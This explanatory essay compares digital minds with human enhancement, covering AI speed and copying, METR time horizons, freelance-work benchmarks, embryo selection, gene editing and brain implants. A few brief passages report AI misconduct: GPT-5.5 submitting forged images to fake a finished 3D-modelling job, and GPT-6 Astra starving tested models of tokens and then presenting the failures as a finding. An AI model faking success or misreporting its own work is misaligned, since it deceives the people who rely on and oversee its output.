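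The supply of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped processors equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which would match the computing power of about two million human brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate. That is about twice the total Restrepo cited for all the world's computers, so labour's share of income could fall sooner than the earlier calculation suggested.

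### Editing a mind

People have improved their tools for thousands of years while the basic design of the brain has stayed the same, but the owner of a digital mind could change the mind itself. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so improving a digital mind's algorithms could matter more than running it on faster hardware.

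Sotala expected this to be easier for artificial minds than for uploads, because designers could make an artificial mind easy to understand and it might even read its own design documents. But developers train today's models instead of writing them, and no design document explains what each of a model's billions of numbers does. In this respect the models resemble uploads. An upload could try the effects of drugs or surgery on copies of itself and keep the changes that worked, and developers similarly train many versions of a model and keep the best.

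Models can also help design their successors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that the rate of progress at Anthropic has doubled, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

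A digital mind could also gain new mental modules that each specialise in one kind of information. One of Sotala's examples is a "codic cortex", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would let a mind perceive computer code the way people perceive colour. Just as a blue cup looks blue in both sunlight and lamplight, two programs that do the same thing would look the same even if they were written differently. Developers have got some of the benefit without designing such a module. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) has made models much better at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

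Motivation is adjustable too. Sotala describes copying an upload while it is rested and keen, running the copy until it tires, then deleting it and starting again from the rested version. Many people would consider each deletion a killing. An artificial mind might never get bored at all. Adjusting motivation risks what Sotala calls wireheading, where a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. For example, an upload worried about its friends dying might give itself the delusion that they live forever.

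Today's models also sometimes fake success. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of its 3D model for a modelling job in a test of freelance work. Only someone who opened the 3D model itself could have caught this. Digital minds' ability to work without tiring is less valuable if a person has to check everything they do.

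### Copying workers and skills

Copying a trained mind avoids the cost of raising another worker, which Sotala puts at $216,000 to $252,000 for an American child up to age 18. The supply of hardware limits how many copies can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The human workforce, by comparison, grows by about 1% a year.

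Copies that shared one set of goals could work together without needing bosses or contracts to keep them honest. Sotala doubts that uploads would do this automatically, since they might cooperate no better than people do now. Copies also share the original's blind spots, so a hundred of them checking one another's work would probably miss mistakes that a hundred different people would catch.

Digital minds might also pass on skills directly. Every human apprentice starts more or less from the beginning, but when a developer trains a new skill into a model, every copy has it as soon as the update goes out. Sharing skills would be harder for uploads, because a skill learned by a brain may not separate cleanly from the rest of what the brain knows.

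| Advantage | Artificial minds | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Yes, several-fold so far | Yes, with fast enough hardware |
| Parallel power and memory | Yes | Uncertain, since a copied brain may have no use for the extra |
| Better algorithms | Yes, mostly by retraining | By trial and error on copies |
| New mental modules | Partly, through training | Hard without understanding the brain |
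| Adjustable motivation | Yes, with a risk of faked success | Yes, by restarting from a rested copy |
| Copying | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer of skills | Yes, between copies of one model | Only if skills can be separated |

### What tests of working systems show

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model would succeed half the time. A 27-hour horizon therefore indicates the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model may finish them in much less than 27 hours.

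In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes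 to 5 hours.

The measure also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Most of the tasks are self-contained pieces of software work, and the people METR times start them without prior context. METR says a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who knows the project well might take much less.

Results from inside AI companies are correspondingly lower. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam's ratios imply that at an 80% success rate, the agents' horizon on OpenAI's real work drops to about 12 minutes. Success in these companies seems to depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

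The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do a whole job that somebody would pay for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元, the typical project took a professional 11.5 hours, and human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

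The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the July gain came from a larger budget of up to $150 a project and from a second agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. The freelancers' projects averaged about $600, so Fable 5 was cheap when it succeeded, but an employer also has to pay for the failures and for someone to spot them. AI judges can't yet do that job, since they overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

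The index covers only work that people can deliver as files, and it leaves out the long relationships in which a worker learns what a client really wants. The research group Epoch AI tried to get closer to that kind of work by testing models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the standards required of a human employee, but a manager would still have sent back every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

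The cost of AI is falling as quickly as its ability is improving. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one science test, the price fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The rate varies a lot with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. At 13-fold, the $26.54 task would cost about $2 next year and 16 cents the year after. But these estimates are for a fixed level of performance. Someone who always wants the best model may pay as much as before, or more, and a low price per question doesn't help with work that the model can't do.

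### What holds the advantage back

An obvious objection is that physical processes limit how much time faster thinking can save. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight of trials and approval, even infinitely fast thinking would save at most two years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research will have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030, but also that there will be strong incentives to break through the bottlenecks. For example, better thinking might save years of trials by identifying in advance which drugs would fail.

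Delays also occur in work done entirely on computers. METR says the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious results. If the process takes ten days, a model that finished its runs instantly would shorten it to nine. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown that this yields 3.1 times as much science.

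Slow experiments shrink a machine's lead over human scientists but don't reverse it, because both have to wait for the same trial. A rule that only a licensed human may approve the trial would help humans compete, because it restricts only the machine.

Another objection is that people know things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or when a client is unhappy. Sotala's survey barely covers this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge protects workers at present, and it helps explain why models do worse in a real office than on METR's tasks. But machines can learn some of it by practice, as people do. Driving is a bodily skill that nobody can fully write down, yet driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities. A company that has taught one car to drive can put the same software in all its other cars.

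The last objection is that AI ability is very uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too, so this unevenness is a poor reason to expect a permanent human advantage.

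While machines' abilities remain uneven, people are still valuable because they do the parts that machines can't. According to eWeek, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks on which they succeeded. Better models also make people more productive at their share of the work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model.

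Amdahl's law also describes how this arrangement could end. If a machine does 90% of a job a hundred times faster than a person, and a person still does the other 10%, the job goes about nine times faster. The person is now the bottleneck, so the employer has a strong reason to automate the rest. If a machine then learns to do the last 10% just as fast, the job goes a hundred times faster instead of nine, and the employer no longer needs the person.

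## How far drugs, embryo selection and gene editing could raise human ability

People could try to raise their own abilities to stay ahead of machines at the last parts of a job that humans still do better. Drugs take effect within hours. Embryo selection can only help a child who hasn't been born yet, and gene editing might one day work on embryos or adults.

### What stimulants do for healthy people

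*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a drug with a placebo. The drugs were modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders, and two stimulants for attention disorders, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ test.

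| Drug | Overall effect | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| D-amphetamine | None found | None found |

An effect of 0.21 would move an average person ahead of about 58% of people while the drug is active. If it carried over to IQ, it would be worth about 3 points, but these studies tested narrower skills such as recall and attention. Roberts and colleagues conclude that users believe in the drugs more than the evidence justifies. The studies left out sleep-deprived people. Modafinil might help them more, but only by bringing them back to normal.

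The drugs may work less well on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Elizabeth Bowman, Peter Bossaerts and colleagues tested all three drugs on people solving the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without going over a weight limit. People on the drugs put in more effort, but the quality of their effort fell.

### Choosing among embryos

Genes have a lasting effect, and parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among embryos by their genes. A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them, removes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. Software then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait such as height or IQ. The clinic transfers the embryo with the best score first and moves down the list if the pregnancy fails.

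The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

$$\text{gain} = m_n \times \sigma \times r$$

Here *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, *σ* is the standard deviation among sibling embryos in what their genes contribute to IQ, and *r* is the accuracy of the predictor, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. With ten embryos, a spread of 7.5 points and an accuracy of 0.3,

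$$1.54 \times 7.5 \times 0.3 \approx 3.5 \text{ IQ points}$$

The 7.5 comes from a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their estimate that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average, and compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The formula gives 11.5 only if *r* is 1, so their estimate assumes a perfect predictor.

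Each extra embryo helps less than the last. The multiplier *m* is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Making the score more accurate is therefore more promising than collecting more eggs, at least while eggs have to come from a woman's ovaries.

Most disagreement about embryo selection is about how accurately genetic scores predict IQ. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated from 2016 data that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variation in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at 14% and reports that published genetic scores explain only 4.9%. Only half of a population's genetic variation lies between siblings, so if a score explains a share *v* of the variation in IQ, the expected gain from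 choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is 1.54 × 15 × √(*v*/2) IQ points.

| Share of variation explained | Equivalent *r* | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (published scores) | 0.31 | 3.6 points |
| 14% (the lower ceiling) | 0.53 | 6 points |
| 33% (Gwern's ceiling) | 0.81 | 9 points |
| 50% (implied by Shulman and Bostrom's figure) | 1 | 11.5 points |

The two ceilings differ partly because Gwern's comes from studies of unrelated people. Well-off families pass on money and schooling as well as genes, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies mistook the effects of these advantages for genetic effects. Siblings share a home, so a fair test is whether the sibling with the higher genetic score does better. The lower ceiling uses sibling data, but it may be somewhat too low because short, noisy intelligence tests hide part of any genetic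 effect.

Nucleus Genomics claims much more. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticised its $5,999 embryo service as marketing that disregards legitimate science. In September 2026, Nucleus said its Vitruvian model could select for 14 IQ points, but Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* notes that the company's own white paper shows a smaller gain.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the figure as a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would gain only about 7 points over a random pick, which would on average fall midway between them. Even a 7-point gain would require a score that explains about 19% of the variation in IQ, nearly four times as much as published scores do.

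Real clinics would achieve smaller gains than the formula predicts. Gwern puts the typical number of embryos at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With these losses and the polygenic scores available in 2016, Gwern's model gave average gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points for two groups of real patients. A score twice as accurate would raise the gain to about one point. For comparison, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.

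Doctors mostly advise against using these scores, even for disease. The literature review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports warnings from professional societies that the method isn't ready for clinics. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by genetic risk of breast cancer with choosing them by the usual visual grading. The embryos picked by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether this difference would change a child's health. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus still offers predictions of intelligence.

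Small average gains could still matter to a society if many parents chose them. So few people have an IQ above 145 that raising everyone's IQ by 3.5 points would roughly double their share of the population. A country might then have twice as many people capable of the most demanding research, but they would be no cleverer than today's best researchers. Gwern also doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for such gains.

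### Many generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would fit several generations of selection into a few years. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat these steps to accumulate genetic changes before anyone became pregnant.

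Ten rounds at 11.5 points each would add 115 points, and ten at 3.5 points would add 35. Both sums are too high, because each round leaves less variation to select from, and a score fitted to people alive today probably becomes less accurate for embryos ten generations later. Bostrom nevertheless suggested in *Superintelligence* that the full range of genetic technologies might make new people smarter on average than anyone who has ever lived.

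That would take an average IQ of roughly 190, since about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above the mean. An IQ score measures how someone ranks among other people, so it means little when there is nobody to rank them against. A child of iterated embryo selection might be extraordinary, or whatever helped at 130 might give no further benefit at 190.

According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Gwern thought the method was more than ten years away, possibly decades, and guessed that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Avoiding inbreeding takes either many donors or a lot of effort to remove harmful genes, so the child would be less closely related to the parents, which some parents wouldn't want.

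The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, was interested in iterated selection for a different reason. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that it might be the only way besides uploading to make people intelligent enough to improve the odds that the first general AI would be friendly. But the institute couldn't tell whether iterated selection would help or do harm. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, or they might just build it sooner, because the work of building AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

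### What gene editing would have to get right

Embryo selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already carry. Gene editing could add others, and it doesn't depend on having many embryos. Gwern lists the main limits of editing as the number of safe edits, the error rate, and the difficulty of knowing which variants to change.

A polygenic score can predict a trait without identifying the variants that cause it. Suppose a variant with no effect sits next to a useful one that affects the brain, and parents nearly always pass on the two together. Choosing an embryo with the first variant will usually select the second too, but editing only the first into an embryo would do nothing. Geneticists have found many more variants that predict intelligence than variants they know to cause differences in it.

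Any one edit would also do little. To take invented numbers, if each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would need 75 of them. If each edit has a probability *e* of causing serious harm, the chance that an embryo comes through *k* edits unharmed is

$$(1-e)^k$$

If each edit carries a 1% risk of harm, an embryo has a 47% chance of surviving 75 edits unharmed. If only half the edits hit variants that matter, the laboratory needs 150 edits for the same effect, and the chance drops to 22%. Reducing the risk to 0.1% per edit would raise it to 86%. Editing tools therefore have to become more accurate, and geneticists have to know better which variants matter, before editing could beat embryo selection by much.

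Delivering a gene editor to an embryo is fairly easy, because the editor has to reach only one or a few cells. In an adult, it would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps out most large molecules, and then reach a large share of the brain's neurons. Some genes that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them at 40 might have no effect. Editing adults would still have a great advantage, because nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up.

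The gene edits made in people so far have been much simpler. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after editing a single gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease by correcting one DNA error in his liver cells. Neither case was an attempt to change the brain.

Companies have started working on embryos again. KTVU Fox 2's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) quotes the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, who expected the company to begin by editing human embryos in dishes and watching them for 14 days or longer. That is far from producing a healthy child, and further from showing that editing made the child cleverer. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) observes that some families are already paying for a possible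 genetic advantage that others can't buy.

### Twenty years against 3.6 months

A couple who choose an embryo today will have a baby in about nine months and a new worker about twenty years after that. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. During the pregnancy alone, it would grow about 5.7 times, from 27 hours for the best public models to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

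This trend must slow or lose its meaning well before the childhood ends. Twenty years would include about 67 doublings, by which point the trend would reach tasks that would take a person millions of times the age of the universe.

A whole career is about 80,000 hours of work. Starting from tasks of 27 hours, AI would need 11.5 doublings to reach tasks that long. That would take about three and a half years, when the child would not yet be three. If AI's time horizons for ordinary office work are 40 times shorter, in line with Naam's comparison, it would need another 5.3 doublings, and the child would be four by then.

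AI progress would have to slow about fourfold, starting now, for the child to reach working age first. That could happen if hardware runs short, or if the skills METR measures never amount to the judgment a career requires. But the child's advantage is only a few IQ points, so it would matter little even if the AI forecast were badly wrong.

The genetic trend is uncertain too. Scores may improve quickly as researchers collect more DNA and better test results, but genes limit how far they can improve. Each improvement also benefits only children conceived after it, whereas an AI company can retrain its model and replace every copy. Parents who wait two years for a better score might gain a point or two, while AI might go through nearly seven doublings in that time.

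### The case for a biological explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) expects inherited improvements to accumulate slowly, over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". The benefits of drugs are short-lived and don't build on each other. Pearce hopes that adults will edit their own genes, become better at genetics, and use that skill to make better edits. Later this century, easy-to-use software would let people do this without understanding the DNA themselves, much as most computer users never see machine code.

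The length of each enhancement cycle matters a great deal. Suppose every round makes people 10% better at designing the next one. After a century, they would be 46% better if each round takes a 25-year generation, but almost seven times as good if adults can undergo a round every five years. Pearce is right that only adult editing could lead to rapid, compounding improvement.

There also seems to be plenty of room for improvement in the genome. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, thinks it is feasible to greatly increase human intelligence and that changing genomes before birth is the most promising way to do it. A simple model shows why people find this plausible. If *N* variants have equal effects, and each is as common as its alternative, a person with the better version of every one would be √(2*N*) genetic standard deviations above average. For 1,000 variants,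 that is about 45 standard deviations, compared with about 6 for the luckiest person in a billion.

Nobody expects a brain to improve by 45 standard deviations, because adding up small genetic effects ignores physical limits such as the energy a brain can use and the size of head that can pass through a birth canal (Pearce imagines biohackers reshaping the skull). The model supports the weaker claim that natural reproduction has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible genetic combinations, and that some untried ones are probably better than any so far.

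Pearce cites an experiment in which scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same edit could make another to dull the pain, but concedes that the number of factors to consider would soon grow. Testing each combination would be slow. Pearce says that long-term trials would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals, so biohackers would go ahead without formal trials and discover the side effects by experimenting on themselves.

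Artificial minds could speed up the search by identifying causal variants, designing safer editors and predicting which changes conflict. Pearce expects biohackers to use AI this way. But an AI that could redesign the human brain would already be doing some of the hardest research there is, so the first people to benefit would become cleverer but would no longer be needed for that research. Pearce replies that digital computers aren't conscious and so can't have the fullest kind of intelligence. Even if he is right, an employer could still use an unconscious machine to develop a working gene therapy.

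Biological enhancement would have a better chance of competing with AI if AI progress stalled for decades, because it hit a technical limit or because governments stopped it. Children selected as embryos would then have time to grow up, and some might become geneticists who improve the next round of enhancement.

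## What connecting a human to a machine adds

Adults who can't wait a generation for better genes might instead connect a computer to their brain. The surgery takes hours, and the computer's software can improve as quickly as any other software. This is also the only enhancement that could merge a person with a machine, in the sense that a computer would do part of the person's thinking.

### How the devices read and write

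When a neuron fires, it gives off a tiny electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can detect. To learn what the pulses mean, researchers record the user's brain activity as they attempt a set task, such as saying a sentence shown on a screen. A program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds or movements. When the user later tries to say a sentence of their own, the decoder estimates the sounds and a language model picks the most likely words.

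Electrodes that sit closer to the neurons pick up more detail, but placing them there disturbs more tissue. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, puts its electrodes inside the brain. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine profile of Noland Arbaugh, the company's first user, describes how a surgeon removed a disc of his skull so that a robot could sew threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Other devices lie on the brain's surface. According to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, these may do less damage, and the loss of single neurons should affect them less because they measure the combined firing of many.

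The company Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. The device travels up the jugular vein to a large blood vessel at the top of the brain, so it has to record through the vessel wall. BCI Intel's *Stentrode* lists it as having 16 electrodes.

A device writes to the brain by passing a current through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. Deep brain stimulation eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease this way, but the signal doesn't convey sentences or ideas. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that speech implants only read from the brain and don't stimulate it to give the user feedback. Their users still see and hear the computer's replies, as everyone else does.

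### What implants have done for people

The most thorough results come from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of one 45-year-old man left paralysed and barely able to speak by the motor neurone disease ALS. Over nearly two years, he used 256 electrodes in his speech cortex for more than 3,800 hours at home, with no researchers present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

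In tests where he repeated set sentences, the device was most accurate when he tried to speak aloud, getting more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute. It was fastest when he mouthed the words silently, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

Implants haven't become faster at speech since 2023, when Stanford Medicine (2023) reported 62 words a minute from another patient with ALS, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. Stanford's system got nearly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary, as did a rival system that reached 78 words a minute. Progress since then has been in accuracy and in getting the equipment out of the laboratory. In a trial that Mass General Brigham describes, two people typed by attempting finger movements, and the faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

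Neuralink has the most users. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people have taken part in its studies and that in November 2026 US regulators let it start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The implant has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Trial Participant Audrey Crews Creates Art With Her Mind*. Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. An able-bodied person with a mouse reaches 8 to 10, according to the company figure given in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Several users have beaten that, including one who passed 10 within a week.

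Paradromics (2026) implanted its first user in June 2026, a woman in her sixties with a motor neurone disease. By September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone in a synthetic voice.

Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that all six people in Synchron's earlier safety trial went a year without a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels. But Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company paused patient enrollment for its second-generation device in November because of trouble with the wire that joins the electrodes to the electronics. Synchron says it has found no safety hazard.

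| Device | Recording channels | Users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis speech implant | 256 | 1 in this study | 56 words a minute; cursor at 2.9 bits a second |
| Neuralink | More than 1,000 | More than 30 | Cursor at more than 10 bits a second |
| Paradromics | Hundreds | First in June 2026 | Free conversation by text and synthetic voice |
| Synchron, first generation | 16 | 10 | Pointing and clicking |

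These devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away. After brain surgery, even the best of them would give a healthy person about as much control of a computer as a mouse does. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that the safety evidence is fragmented and the groups of patients are small, and warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe. None of these devices does any of the user's thinking, so none is a merger, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

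### Merge Labs

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build a closer connection. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced the investment in January and described the company's long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $252 million for the funding round. Merge Labs plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by ultrasound, and keep implants out of brain tissue. OpenAI will help with AI models for the research and expects "much higher bandwidth", meaning more information per second, but its announcement reports no results.

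Ultrasound can already show brain activity indirectly. Blood flow increases where neurons have been active, and sound waves scattered by the blood show the location of the increase. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre. But blood flow responds slowly, so the method can't separate events less than one or two seconds apart, which is about the time it takes to say three to five words in conversation.

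The skull is another obstacle, because ultrasound doesn't easily get through it. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) describes recordings made during surgery and in one patient with a piece of artificial skull that lets ultrasound through. In June 2026 a different company, Aleph, published what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image yet of a living person's brain vessels through an intact skull (*Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). The image shows blood vessels rather than neural activity, and nobody can yet use it to type. Mineault adds that gene therapies might one day let ultrasound detect neural activity directly, which would avoid the delay from blood flow. Merge's molecules might do something similar, if they work.

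### Would more bandwidth help?

Musk's case for Neuralink is mainly about speed. A person can communicate only as fast as they can type or speak, while a computer can send trillions of bits a second. Musk argues that people slow down any AI they work with, and that a faster link would let them keep up.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the person is the slow part. They estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit of new information because English is so predictable. Their estimate is similar for memorising, which needs no hand movement. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded first studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds. There are 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising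 one takes in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. The senses meanwhile collect about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

If a word has five letters and each letter carries one bit, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 3 |
| UC Davis speech implant | 56 | 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
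| Conversation | 150 | 12 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

An implant that removed the need for a keyboard might make an ordinary typist three or four times faster, but dictation software already does that. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes his implant had, and that a telephone would work just as well.

Much higher figures exist, but they measure sensory input. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second over ten months of testing. No person had worn the implant for that long, and the company's tests were on sheep that listened to sounds, so the device was reading what came in through their ears. A person's senses also take in far more than 200 bits a second, and the limit Zheng and Meister describe applies to what the person then does with that information.

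In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body. Someone who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles before thinking about it. The objection seems right about the brain, and it would matter for an implant that controlled a robot's limbs. It matters less to the argument about keeping up with AI at research or management, where people have to know what they are deciding.

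Bits are also a poor measure of a thought's value. A judge who considers a case for a month and then says "guilty" has sent about one bit. That bit may matter more than everything else said in the courtroom, but a faster connection to the judge's brain would not have produced the verdict sooner.

The other half of the bandwidth argument is about getting information into the brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has called for a crash programme of brain technology, in the hope that implants could let people download facts and skills without effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reply in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that screens already bring information from the internet into the brain. The eyes are good at taking in words, so to beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into the person's existing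 beliefs and skills as well as deliver it. Nobody knows the format in which the brain stores those beliefs and skills.

John Horgan makes much the same objection to Koch in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, arguing that scientists are nowhere near cracking the neural code. Speech implants work without anyone having cracked it because researchers can ask a person for a known sentence and record what the brain does. His objection still applies to skills like flying a helicopter, because there is no equivalent test sentence and two pilots' brains probably store the skill differently.

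Claude's 14 million tokens in the 3-SAT result come to roughly ten million words. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would need about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, to read them. Even if a wire delivered the words in a second, the person would still need four months to understand them.

### If the connection were perfect

Even if engineers solved all of this and information passed instantly between brain and machine, the brain would still do its share of the thinking at its own speed. If the brain must do ten minutes of an hour-long job, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to sixfold, even with an infinitely fast machine, because those ten minutes remain. A machine working alone has no such limit. If the brain had to do only one minute, the limit would rise to sixtyfold, but only because the merged worker had left more of the work to the machine.

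The extra time a person takes might still be worthwhile. Suppose a merged worker finishes a project every ten minutes and a machine alone finishes one every minute. Including the person is worthwhile if it makes that one project more valuable than the ten the machine would have finished alone. That could easily be true when choosing which drug to test on patients, but it's much less likely for routine reports.

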